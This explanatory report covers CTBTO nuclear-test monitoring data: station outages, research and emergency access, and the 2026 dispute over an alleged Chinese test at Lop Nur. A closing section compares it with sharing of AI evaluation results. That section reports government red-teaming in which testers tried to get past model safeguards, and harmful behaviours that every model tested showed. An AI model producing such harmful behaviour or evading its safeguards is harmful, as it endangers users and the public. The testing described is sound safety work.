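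Shared data help even less with very small explosions. In May 2019 the head of US military intelligence said Russia had probably carried out low-yield tests on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Russia denied it, and the CTBTO said its network had detected nothing unusual. But the network could miss a sufficiently small test, so states without their own intelligence could neither confirm the accusation nor dismiss it.

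This inequality would exist under any release rule. If the Secretariat issued only verdicts, countries with satellites would keep their advantage, and the others would have less data to question them with. The special studies and free software reduce the gap in analysis, but the treaty does not require anyone to share intelligence.

### When a host stops sending

The system's most serious weakness is that host countries own and operate the stations. On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, in northern Russia, killed five nuclear engineers and two military personnel. Three seismic stations and one infrasound station in the monitoring network recorded it. The Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped transmitting on 10 August, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August.

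The United States later said that the accident involved a nuclear reaction that occurred while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Although the accident was not a nuclear test, Russia had a plausible motive for withholding the measurements, because particles in the air could have given foreign experts clues about the missile's reactor.

Russia gave two explanations for the missing data. The operators of its national data centre told the IDC that there had been a technical failure. Sergei Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, said that sending the data was voluntary and that the accident had nothing to do with the CTBTO. Both statements can be true, but a government does not usually need to defend its right to stop transmitting when the cause is an ordinary network fault.

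Stations sometimes break down. In 2025 the CTBTO made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing, including a Russian radionuclide station, and work was under way to renew equipment at Bilibino. Chinese stations also had frequent interruptions in 2019. But four Russian stations are unlikely to have failed independently within a few days of the accident. A fault in a shared communications link or an order from Moscow could have cut off several at once. The timing and Ryabkov's statement make an order more likely, but there is no public proof of one.

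By 20 August, the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, had reported that Bilibino and Zalesovo were working again and sending the data they had stored. Russia eventually resumed transmission from the other stations. If Russia sent everything, the interruption only delayed other states' access to the measurements.

The CTBTO could do little in the meantime. The Protocol requires the IDC to notify those responsible at once when a station falls below the agreed standard, which meant telling Russia that its stations had stopped sending data. If the treaty were in force, the Secretariat would also have to report an unresolved problem to the Executive Council, which could ask Russia to fix it within a set time, inform all the parties or refer the matter to their Conference.

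Russia might have had a legal defence even then. Article IV forbids states to interfere with the verification system, but the ban is "without prejudice" to their right to protect sensitive activities unrelated to the treaty, which could include a missile accident. The better reading is that a host may keep information about the missile secret but may not switch off the station, because another paragraph requires the host to provide the station's data and makes no exception for secrets. Switching off the station would also stop it from detecting anything else in the air, including traces of a nuclear test.

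Distributing the data equally to all member states made the interruption hard to hide, since any member's data centre could notice that the data had stopped. Other countries also had their own instruments, and Norway's radiation authority reported radioactive iodine near the Russian border.

Replacing a station that has stopped sending data is harder. The treaty allows temporary arrangements to cover a gap in the network, but only if the states directly affected agree, so a host that wanted the gap could refuse a substitute on its territory. The Conference could also suspend a state's rights under the treaty, which might include its access to the data. That would hurt a small country that relied on the IDC much more than it would hurt Russia, which has its own satellites and sensors.

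## Giving scientists and emergency services access to test-ban data

The stations that monitor the world for nuclear tests also record earthquakes, whales, erupting volcanoes and radioactivity from damaged reactors. These recordings are useful to scientists and emergency services, but a person normally needs a government's nomination to get them. The CTBTO has therefore made some exceptions. Research organizations can obtain particular data under contract, and tsunami warning centres receive live data under standing agreements. During other emergencies, the CTBTO and its members have had to work out what to share.

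### The contract for researchers

Outside researchers apply through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), whose contracts go back to 2011, according to *CTBTO International Monitoring System Data for Science* (2018). The conditions come from the CTBTO's *vDec*, the current web page for applicants, and from an older policy that the member states approved. Together they amount to this procedure:

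1. An organization submits a proposal that describes its project and the data it needs. Individuals generally cannot apply on their own.
2. The Secretariat checks that the project is scientifically viable and fits the policy.
3. All the participants sign a confidentiality contract, as does the person legally responsible for the organization. The data are free.
4. The organization names at most three people who may request data, and gives their nationalities.
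5. The IDC supplies only the data the project needs, for a particular period and region, and ends the access when the contract ends.
6. The researchers send the Secretariat an advance copy of any publication or presentation. If it raises no objection within five working days, the text counts as approved.

The CTBTO wrote the policy for organizations it had hired to help develop the monitoring network. But the policy also permits use for "the purposes stated in the contracts", a phrase broad enough to cover a study of whales or the climate.

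Users may not pass the data to anyone else, so a reader who doubts a published result can't get the recordings from its authors and has to apply for a separate contract. The ban on giving researchers screened bulletins protects the IDC's own results more than the underlying information, because a seismologist with the right recordings could run similar screening tests.

The five-day rule favours the researcher, because the approval takes effect even if the Secretariat is slow or nobody there reads the paper. The review is also narrow, at least in principle, since staff check only that the text is limited to "scientific achievements". That phrase, which the policy doesn't define, might allow the Secretariat to stop a researcher from using the data to accuse a country of a secret test. The policy also doesn't explain what happens after an objection. The web page leaves the five-day rule out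 of its list of conditions, but the rule presumably still applies, because the CTBTO grants access only within the terms of the policy.

Under the policy, scientific publications may include as much of the data as they need to show the result, but under the conditions on the web page, researchers may publish their findings but not the data "in their raw form". An earlier version of the CTBTO page had the same ban. A researcher could satisfy both the policy and the conditions by publishing a graph of a signal without the measurements behind it. Releasing the measurements would be harder to justify, even if other scientists needed them to check the result, and the signed contract would have to settle whether this was allowed.

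The CTBTO reports that vDEC had 28 active contracts at the end of 2025, with 60 users in 13 countries. Far more scientists seem to get the data through their governments. In 2011 the CTBTO said that over 1,200 academic and scientific institutions were receiving its data and analyses.

Scientists in countries that have not signed the treaty cannot rely on a government nomination. *Nuclear monitoring body urges scientists to use its data* (2015) reports that the CTBTO has encouraged them to look for partners who could help them get access. The partner could not forward the recordings, so the foreign scientist would have to join the project and sign the contract too.

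### Who approved the emergency releases

Contracts suit research that can wait for a review. The CTBTO and its members have handled emergencies differently each time:

| Release | Recipients | Who approved it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warnings | National warning centres | The Preparatory Commission | Data from 2005, after the tsunami of December 2004; agreement with UNESCO in 2010 |
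| Fukushima accident, March 2011 | The IAEA and the World Health Organization | The Secretariat, at their request; no known vote by members | About a week after the accident |
| Fukushima accident, March 2011 | The public | Individual governments, starting with Austria | About a week for Austria, longer for others |
| Lost submarine ARA San Juan, November 2017 | Argentina, then the public | Apparently the Secretariat | Eight days after the sound, about three after analysts began looking for it |

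### Tsunami warnings

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 2004 killed more than 230,000 people. CTBTO stations had recorded the earthquake that caused it, but some members thought at the time that the data were only for test monitoring. Randy Bell, a later director of the IDC, said that governments changed their minds "very quickly" after the disaster (Oleson, 2015, *Beyond the bomb*). Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish scientist who once headed the CTBTO's radionuclide development unit, remembered "years of discussion" (Butler, *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out*). The dates partly support both men, since data began to flow in 2005 (CTBTO, 2012) but the formal agreement with UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural organization, took another five years.

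A country that wants the live data designates a warning centre, which UNESCO must recognise, and then signs an agreement with the CTBTO. The centre receives recordings from seismic and hydroacoustic stations in near real time, and the country remains responsible for warning its own population. By the end of 2025, 23 centres in 22 countries had agreements, according to the CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*. The CTBTO also claims its data can arrive up to three minutes sooner than data from some other sources.

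All 22 countries have signed the test-ban treaty, so their governments were already entitled to the recordings. The agreement sends the recordings straight to the people on duty. Because release is approved in advance, nobody in Vienna has to approve it after an earthquake, while a tsunami is approaching.

### Radioactivity from Fukushima

The tsunami arrangement did not cover radioactivity. When the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan began releasing it in March 2011, the CTBTO had about 60 stations that could measure radioactive particles, and it sent the results to its members every day. Butler reported that the CTBTO could not publish the results because its members had never given it the role of doing so for nuclear accidents.

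On 17 March, six days after the earthquake, the IAEA and the World Health Organization asked for the data, and the CTBTO soon announced that it had begun sharing them. It did not mention a decision by the member states in the announcement. The states may have agreed informally, or the Secretariat may have thought it had the power to help other international bodies.

The public had to rely on individual governments for the data. Austria's weather service posted CTBTO data on its website after what Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian disarmament official, called "a very short discussion", according to CJR's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013). Germany and the Philippines released data later. De Geer believed that Swedish law let his country do what it wanted with the data, but he called the data's confidentiality a "grey zone". That description fits the treaty's unclear wording.

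The public's access to the measurements therefore depended at first on one willing government, Austria's, which decided what to put on its public website. The CTBTO had also made forecasts for its members of where the radioactivity would travel, and these appeared on television around the world. The CTBTO later put the forecasts' accuracy at 95%, because the radioactivity mostly reached the stations within hours of the predicted time.

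A UN report on the response to the accident called arrangements between the CTBTO and other organizations "critical" for a rapid response. It recommended that the IAEA set up a worldwide display of radiation readings and ask the CTBTO for data. In 2012 the CTBTO joined the committee that coordinates international agencies' responses to nuclear emergencies, according to the CTBTO's *The 11 March Japan Disaster*. It has also signed a practical arrangement with the IAEA. These steps should help agencies get the data next time, but the public would probably still depend on what agencies and governments chose to publish.

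### The lost submarine

The Argentine submarine ARA San Juan disappeared on 15 November 2017 with 44 people on board. The CTBTO's automatic system flagged nothing, because it is designed to detect nuclear explosions and tends to reject weaker or unrelated sounds. On 20 November analysts began searching the underwater recordings by hand. They found a short, sharp sound that had reached stations at Ascension Island in the Atlantic and the Crozet Islands in the Indian Ocean.

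The CTBTO told the Argentine authorities as soon as it was confident of the result, and made a public statement on 23 November. A day later the CTBTO (2017) published the time and coordinates of the event, but it did not release the recordings. The public statements do not mention a vote by member states, so the Secretariat probably acted on its own authority. Publication was easy to defend because Argentina needed the information and nobody was accusing another government of anything.

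An Argentine navy spokesman said that the sound was "consistent with an explosion". Mario Zampolli, a CTBTO engineer, agreed that it could be one but said this was not certain, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear test ban body heard noise near last known position* (2017). On 1 December the navy dropped a depth charge in the area to test how well the two stations could detect and locate an explosion, and both recorded it. Searchers found the wreck almost a year later at a depth of 900 metres, very close to the location the CTBTO had estimated, as Haralabus of the CTBTO reported. The estimate did not help to save the crew or lead searchers to the wreck quickly.

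### Stations that are already open

Host countries are free to publish what their own stations record. During the Fukushima crisis the Philippine Nuclear Research Institute released measurements from the CTBTO station at Tanay, and Vietnamese media reported on them regularly. Terry Wallace of Los Alamos National Laboratory told Oleson that researchers have long shared seismic data, so hosts are probably more willing to release it than other data.

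An outsider can therefore see part of the network without a contract, but the host countries decide which part. For many years after signing the treaty, China did not share its stations' data even with the IDC. It agreed in 2013 to supply data from ten sites, according to Physics Today's *China agrees to participate in nuclear test ban data sharing* (2013), and its stations began transmitting early the next year.

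### Should the CTBTO open all its data?

Supporters of more openness want different things. De Geer said in 2011 that everything should be "totally open". *Researchers call for nuclear data release* (Brumfiel, 2011) reports that Wolfgang Weiss, of Germany's radiation protection agency, wanted the members to approve new rules for sharing data with scientists and international bodies. Kmentt said that relevant data must be public after a nuclear disaster but saw a need for secrecy when a test is suspected.

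The scientific argument for wider access is that more analysts would notice more. Weiss and his colleagues could not explain some of the Fukushima measurements. Radioactivity had reached the Southern Hemisphere faster than expected, and the proportions of different forms of xenon looked odd, possibly because some instruments needed recalibrating. Explaining such results would also help the network trace a nuclear test.

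Bell argued that outside researchers improve the CTBTO's own methods. A signal that one scientist studies may be noise to an analyst looking for explosions, and a better method for finding that signal can help the analyst detect smaller explosions that it would otherwise mask. This is a good argument for giving scientists access, and vDEC already provides it. Complete openness would mainly help people who cannot get a contract or a government nomination, and those who want to check a result without waiting for either.

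A recent dispute shows why it is useful to re-examine the recordings. In February 2026 US officials accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reanalysed that day's recordings with a method that compares new signals with those of earlier events and can reveal small events that routine analysis misses.

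But opening the CTBTO's data would not necessarily settle such a case. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, thinks recordings from more seismic stations could settle it. He means stations in China's national earthquake network, which the CTBTO does not control and is mostly closed to outsiders.

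Public trust is another reason for openness, though publishing data may not be enough to earn it. During the Fukushima crisis, more than 600 media outlets cited CTBTO data. Annika Thunborg, then the organization's spokeswoman, attributed the accurate coverage and reporters' trust to the time her staff had spent with each reporter. Peter Rickwood, who wrote the CJR article and had worked in the CTBTO's press office, supported wider access but warned that few journalists could interpret even basic radiation data.

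Specialists can also misjudge early data. In the first week, De Geer saw no high levels of the elements that would indicate a large meltdown at Fukushima. He was speaking only of the data so far, but a worried reader could easily have missed that qualification. Brumfiel reported three months later that other isotopes in the network's data had been an early sign of a meltdown in at least one reactor. Seismic event lists can instead cause false alarms. Oleson reported that analysts reviewed 100 to 300 new events on a typical day, and sometimes more than 1,000. If the CTBTO published its automatic lists immediately, somebody could find a suspicious event near a rival's territory almost every week.

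The strongest objection is that the hosts might not agree. According to De Geer, some members wanted all the data classified, although he did not name them. Lassina Zerbo, then director of the IDC, said the decision belonged to the countries that paid for the network. A host that objected to publication could stop transmitting, as Russia apparently did in 2019, and the members would lose the data too. Hosts would have most reason to do this with radioactivity measurements, which reveal more than recordings of earthquakes.

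Complete openness would also give states less reason to join, since they could get the data without being members. Zerbo, who later headed the CTBTO's Secretariat, promoted the scientific uses of the data to governments that cared little about nuclear tests. He also urged Indian institutions to cooperate with the CTBTO, hoping that India might eventually join the data exchange.

Political misuse is a weaker reason for secrecy, because governments already have the data and can quote them selectively. The members-only rule did not prevent the US officials who accused China from citing a recording from a CTBTO station in Kazakhstan. Secrecy in such a case mainly makes it harder for independent experts to check the accusation.

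A reasonable compromise would be to publish seismic, underwater and infrasound recordings after a fixed delay, perhaps a year, and to release radioactivity measurements only with the host country's consent. Researchers would lose little by the delay, and analysts would have time to correct early mistakes. Delayed data would be useless in an emergency, so the CTBTO would still need agreements covering nuclear accidents and searches at sea, like those it has with the tsunami centres.

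## Making a public statement about a disputed event

In February 2026, the United States accused China of a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur on 22 June 2020. The CTBTO issued two public statements in response within 11 days. They are compatible, but readers could easily mistake the later one for a retraction of the earlier one.

### Eleven days in February

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, made the accusation on 6 February at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva. In the passage reproduced in New Paradigms Forum's *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, he said China had carried out a "yield producing" test on that date and was preparing others in the hundreds of tons. He also said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves. The passage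 gives a date but no time of day or measurement. The US delegation asked the Conference to circulate the speech, DiNanno (2026), as an official document.

The CTBTO replied the same day. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, said that the monitoring network could detect nuclear explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. He added that on 22 June 2020 the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics" of a nuclear test, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed "that determination".

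China's ambassador, Shen Jian, complained of American "hype" about a Chinese nuclear threat but did not directly address the allegation, according to the Washington Examiner's *US accuses China of secret nuclear testing*. The foreign ministry denied it outright on 11 February. Its spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own tests, according to Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*. The suspicion about motive had some basis, though a government with a motive to accuse may still be right. President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this just before making the accusation.

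On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, presented evidence at the Hudson Institute, a think tank in Washington. Station PS23 in Kazakhstan, part of the CTBTO's network, had measured a signal of magnitude 2.75 from Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. Yeaw said the signal fitted neither a mining blast nor an earthquake and was very unlikely to be anything but "a singular explosion", according to ThePrint's *‘Not consistent with earthquake’* (2026). He put the time at 09:18 UTC. Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* reports that China's embassy in Washington called the claim "entirely unfounded".

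That day the CTBTO (2026) published its second statement. The network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" at 09:18, near 40.65° N, 89.22° E and 41.08° N, 89.63° E. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence.

### Why the statements seemed to conflict

On 6 February the CTBTO gave a conclusion, that it had found no sign of a nuclear test. On 17 February it reported an observation and explained why it could not interpret it. Both statements can be true, because a network can record a signal that is too weak to identify.

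The word "consistent" causes the problem. If nobody knows what caused the two small events, a small nuclear explosion remains possible, so in everyday English the events are consistent with one. The statements agree only if the CTBTO meant, more narrowly, that no event was strong enough and similar enough to an explosion to count as a suspected test. It almost certainly did, since it had given the 500-tonne limit a few sentences earlier, but it did not say that the limit applied to its conclusion.

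The CTBTO also changed its description of the limit, from saying in the first statement that the network could "detect" explosions of 500 tonnes or more to saying in the second that it could "identify" events consistent with such explosions. "Identify" is better, because the network detects much weaker events. Liang cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who wrote in 2020 that comparison with old recordings might reveal explosions of a few tons or less at known test sites. A reader who took "detect" literally would have expected the network to record nothing below 500 tonnes, and would have been surprised by the two events 11 days later.

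The limit matters because the treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. Floyd told reporters in April that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. A negative finding can therefore rule out a large test in ordinary rock, but it cannot show that a country has kept to the treaty.

Even specialists read the first statement differently. Kitov thought it left three possibilities: the event was below the network's threshold, the IDC had missed it, or it never happened. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, took the statement as support for the view that no seismic event had occurred at the site.

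Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, asked why the CTBTO had waited more than ten days to mention the two events, and suggested that the US government and the Secretariat may have been in contact. A simpler explanation is that the second statement answered "further media inquiries" about a "specific time", which the US government had by then made public, and a faint signal is much easier to find when you know the minute. But the CTBTO has not said whether its staff already knew about the two events on 6 February, and its reference to "more detailed analyses" suggests that they had examined the day of the events closely.

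### What independent analysts found

NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, also found a small signal from the region at 09:18. It compared the strength of two types of seismic wave in the signal. An explosion pushes rock outwards and mainly produces compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground in the direction they travel. In an earthquake, blocks of rock slide past each other, which usually produces stronger shear waves that shake the ground from side to side. The signal had strong compressional waves, as an explosion would.

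This was not enough for NORSAR to call it an explosion. Earthquakes send out different waves in different directions, and a single station may lie where the shear waves are weak. NORSAR had only one good station. It concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation, and Ben Dando, its head of seismology and verification, told NPR that a natural event was still possible (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). According to Osugi, NORSAR estimated the size at 3 to 15 tonnes.

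The seismologist Steven Gibbons examined the recording that the US government had released and noticed another signal, from a similar direction, about ten seconds before the one labelled as an explosion. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, a blog post that quotes him, adds that he had not yet published a conclusion. His observation fits the CTBTO's account of two events better than Yeaw's account of a "singular explosion".

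A pair of signals could come from an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity around it. SWP's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from a German foreign-policy institute, favours this explanation. It also says that the pattern matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts, which goes well beyond what NORSAR was willing to conclude. *Science* reports that two earthquakes could produce the same pattern.

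The CTBTO's coordinates seem at first to exclude a collapse, because they place the events far apart:

- North to south: 0.43° × 111 km = 48 km
- East to west: 0.41° × 111 km × cos 40.9° = 34 km
- Distance: √(48² + 34²) = 59 km

A cavity cannot collapse 59 kilometres from the explosion that made it. But the CTBTO published no margins of error, and for such weak signals they could be large. When one station locates an event, it has to estimate the direction from which the waves arrived. At a distance of 720 kilometres, a mistake of 5 degrees would move the result by about 63 kilometres, more than the whole gap between the two events. (The 5 degrees are only an illustration.)

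Without the actual margins of error, nobody can tell from the coordinates whether the events happened in one place or two, or whether either took place on the test site. Osugi puts the published locations more than 100 kilometres from the site, while Yeaw spoke of an event "right near" Lop Nur. The IDC normally calculates uncertainties when it locates an event, so the CTBTO could probably have included them.

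Kitov's reanalysis covered a much larger area and did not start from the 09:18 signal. He had only a date from news reports, with no time zone, so he searched three days. Using 76 earlier events for comparison, he found 30 possible new ones, 12 of them on 22 June. Most occurred at times of day that suggested mining or other industry. No analyst had reviewed them, and the paper does not list all their times, so it is unclear whether the 09:18 signal is among them.

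The IDC's reviewed bulletin listed one event in the area on 22 June, with a magnitude of 3.87. It occurred 80 minutes after the disputed signal and roughly 400 kilometres away. Kitov considered it too strong to be mistaken for a possible secret test. The two small events were not in the bulletin, which helps explain why the CTBTO at first said it had found nothing.

A larger event near the same site shows how much a stronger signal helps. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, studied an event of magnitude 4.8, which on the usual scale moves the ground about 100 times as much as one of magnitude 2.75. They could use stations in several parts of the world and compare the waves with those of past earthquakes and nuclear tests in the region. The waves looked more like those from the earthquakes.

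Other kinds of evidence have not settled the matter either. Rodgers and Bermudez found the satellite images from 2020 inconclusive. Osugi noted in March that nobody had announced any radioactive traces. No other government had confirmed the allegation by 17 February, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Yeaw said he had looked at "additional data", but he declined to tell NPR whether the United States had intelligence beyond the public seismic readings. The United States may have stronger evidence than it has released, but the public evidence does not establish a nuclear test.

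### The argument from decoupling

The United States cites decoupling, which means setting off the bomb in a large cavity, to explain why a test worth hiding produced such a weak signal. A bomb that explodes in close contact with rock crushes it and produces strong seismic waves. In a large cavity, the pressure spreads over a much bigger surface, so less of the energy turns into seismic waves.

How much a cavity muffles an explosion depends on its shape and on the rock. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences that put the factor at 70 at best, achieved in salt, and at 20 to 40 in other rock. Kitov reports that long, tunnel-like cavities muffled chemical explosions by a factor of about 5 to 10. The table applies these factors to NORSAR's range and to a 10-ton figure that SWP attributes to the US State Department.

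| Yield the signal suggests without decoupling | True yield, tunnel-like cavity | True yield, cavity in hard rock | True yield, cavity in salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 15–30 tonnes | 60–120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 50–100 tonnes | 200–400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 75–150 tonnes | 300–600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

China's earlier tests at Lop Nur took place in granite and other rock, so the salt column probably does not apply. The remaining range is still wide enough to affect what a test could achieve. According to the National Academies, tests below 100 tons can be useful for checking a weapon's safety and developing simple low-yield devices, while larger ones can help improve more advanced designs.

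These figures show that the signal could have come from a militarily useful test, but not that it did, because every number in the table is based on the assumption that there was an explosion in a cavity. One could multiply the signal from a small earthquake in the same way.

SWP makes this mistake in part of its argument. It argues that a yield of 200 to 400 tons strongly suggests a nuclear explosion, since permitted experiments with chemical explosives are smaller. But it gets that figure only by assuming that the event was a decoupled explosion. Christopher Wright, an independent nuclear analyst, told Science that a chemical explosion of "only a few to several tons" could have produced the shaking. SWP accepts that the evidence as a whole is inconclusive.

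Decoupling also makes an accusation hard to disprove, because the accuser can attribute a weak signal to a better cavity. The best way to test the claim is to look for other traces of the cavity or the bomb. Kitov estimates that hiding a 1-kiloton explosion would take a cavity about 20 metres in radius. Digging one would remove some 33,500 cubic metres of rock, which might be visible in satellite images. He also warns that vaporized rock can seep through cracks to the surface and reveal the test.

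The United States has since tried to improve its own ability to detect low-yield nuclear explosions by setting off chemical explosives underground on 30 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics “Decoupled” Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a decoupled nuclear one. The recordings would give seismologists a known example to compare with signals like the one from 2020, but other countries would benefit only if the United States shared them.

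### The earthquakes in Iran

The CTBTO was much more definite about two seismic events in northern Iran in October 2024, which social media users had claimed were secret nuclear tests. Floyd called them earthquakes and said his staff's analysis had found them "entirely consistent with natural seismic events". He added that countries "breathed a sigh of relief" when the CTBTO made this known.

This was also a verdict, but a more informative one than the statement of 6 February 2026, because it explained events that everyone agreed had happened. In the Chinese case, the CTBTO said only that it had not found a test, which left open whether it had found anything else. The signals from Iran were presumably strong enough for analysts to identify, although Floyd's remarks, as Rudaw reported them, did not include magnitudes.

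If the CTBTO publicly clears a country whenever it can identify an event as an earthquake, people may treat the absence of such a statement as a hint of guilt. China received no such clearance because the signals were too weak to identify their source, which would be equally true if a harmless tremor had caused them. The CTBTO can reduce this effect by explaining each time why it cannot identify an event, as it did on 17 February.

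### By what authority does the Secretariat speak?

The treaty leaves the final judgement to states, and Osugi points out that it has no provision for calculating an explosion's yield. Yet Floyd used the word "determination" on 6 February, and his later remark that the events were "far below" 500 tonnes amounts to a rough estimate of their size. Neither statement cites a decision by the member states, and both are presented as responses to questions from the media.

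He could arguably speak without one. The Secretariat operates the network, so it is the natural body to explain what the network recorded and how sensitive the network is. Saying that an event looks natural is also close to the IDC's event screening and, unlike announcing a nuclear test, does not accuse a state of breaking the ban.

The statement of 17 February fits this division well. It gave the time, the approximate places and the limit of the data, and left the judgement to governments. The statement of 6 February fits less well, because many readers would take "no event consistent with a test" as the Secretariat's answer to the accusation. But the United States was about to cite a CTBTO station as its main evidence, and if the Secretariat had stayed silent, the public would have had only the accuser's description of what that station recorded.

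The CTBTO released the coordinates, although such information normally goes only to members. Yeaw had already disclosed the station, the time and the magnitude, and both governments had access to the recordings, so the release revealed little sensitive information. Still, it would be better for the members to agree on a rule before the next dispute. The Secretariat depends on both the accuser and the accused for money and cooperation, and SWP reported in August that the US contribution for 2026 was still outstanding. A rule made in advance would protect the staff from accusations that they chose their words to please one side.

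### Would a fuller first statement have been better?

The CTBTO could have avoided most of the confusion on 6 February without mentioning any particular signal. It could have said something like this:

> We found no event on 22 June 2020 that we could identify as a nuclear explosion. The network records many smaller events whose cause we cannot determine, so we cannot rule out an explosion well below 500 tonnes.

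Floyd said nearly this on 23 February, when he told the Conference on Disarmament that the network registers "extremely small events" but cannot confidently determine the origin of all of them (Floyd 2026, *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*). If he had said so on 6 February, the second statement would have looked like an example of a known limit.

Naming the two events on 6 February would have been riskier. The United States had not yet given a time, so the CTBTO would have had to choose which faint signals to mention. Kitov's list suggests that there were about a dozen candidates in the region that day. If the CTBTO had published all of them, the United States could have picked whichever suited its case. Publishing only the two near Lop Nur could have led to headlines saying that the CTBTO had confirmed the American claim, before the United States had presented any evidence for it. China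 might also have objected that an international body was helping its accuser.

These risks were much smaller once Yeaw had named the time and the station. The CTBTO could then also have published the margins of error for both locations, the magnitudes, and the number of stations that recorded each event. These details would have let outside experts test both the claim of a single explosion and the idea of a collapsing cavity. They might also have helped the US case, for instance if the margins of error had included the test site. A rule requiring the same details in every disputed case would make the Secretariat publish them whichever side they helped.

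More detail about a weak signal may not reveal its cause. Floyd told the Conference that the treaty provides other tools for such cases: consultations between governments, confidence-building measures and on-site inspections. None is available yet, although he said that states could take voluntary steps in the meantime. In 2023, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency proposed one such step, in which the United States, Russia and China would use radiation detectors to observe one another's permitted experiments, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). SWP reports that the Biden administration also invited the other four recognized nuclear powers to send observers to the Nevada test site, but China and Russia declined.

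## How AI evaluation results resemble nuclear monitoring data and differ from it

No treaty obliges governments to share the results of their AI model tests with each other. In late 2026 such sharing depends on voluntary agreements between governments, and many of the tests depend on companies agreeing to let officials examine their products. An AI evaluation result can include scores, transcripts, the test items and the evaluators' verdict, so a government's promise to share its results could cover anything from one sentence to thousands of pages.

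### What Britain's testers publish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, has tested models since November 2023. According to its review of its first year, it runs automated question sets, asks specialists to try to get dangerous help from a model, and measures whether a model makes ordinary users better at a potentially harmful task. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models in voluntary collaboration with developers, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

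Developers sometimes give the AI Security Institute (AISI) much more than a customer would see. According to the institute, Anthropic and OpenAI provided non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Its policy, which it published when it was called the AI Safety Institute, is to release a selection of results and to restrict proprietary, sensitive and national-security information. It also keeps the details of its methods confidential, because someone who knew them could manipulate the tests.

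In one publication AISI reported on 22 models without naming them. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* gives the totals as 1.8 million attempts to get past safeguards and carry out illicit tasks and more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and reports that every model was vulnerable. At that point AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models. Anonymous results spare a company embarrassment, but a foreign health ministry can't use them to decide whether a particular product is safe for its hospitals.

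AISI says its tests are not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorses a model as safe. It resembles the CTBTO's data centre more than the IAEA in leaving the final judgement to others. However, it does give general opinions. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that at the end of November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AISI to publish a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes his summary that the institute believed, without being certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Such a general opinion is the easiest kind of result to release because it reveals no company's secrets.

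### What governments have promised one another

Governments have shared AI test results with each other before. Alder reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* that in 2024 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with its American counterpart under an agreement between the two institutes. AISI's findings still go to "international counterparts", companies and national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

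The British agreements of late 2026 are worded so loosely that a government could honour either one by sending only a chart of general trends. In October the UK and Canada announced a stronger focus on sharing information about the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, and said they would explore coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026)). A month later the UK and Norway committed only to "explore" cooperation that might include exchanging such knowledge (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*).

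A wider group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, includes institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The United States is a member, but China is not. The AI Security Institute lists a joint test of AI agents from July 2025, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. A year later the network completed its first guidance on good testing practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Joint tests help members compare methods, but taking part in one does not give a member the right to see the results of another member's own tests.

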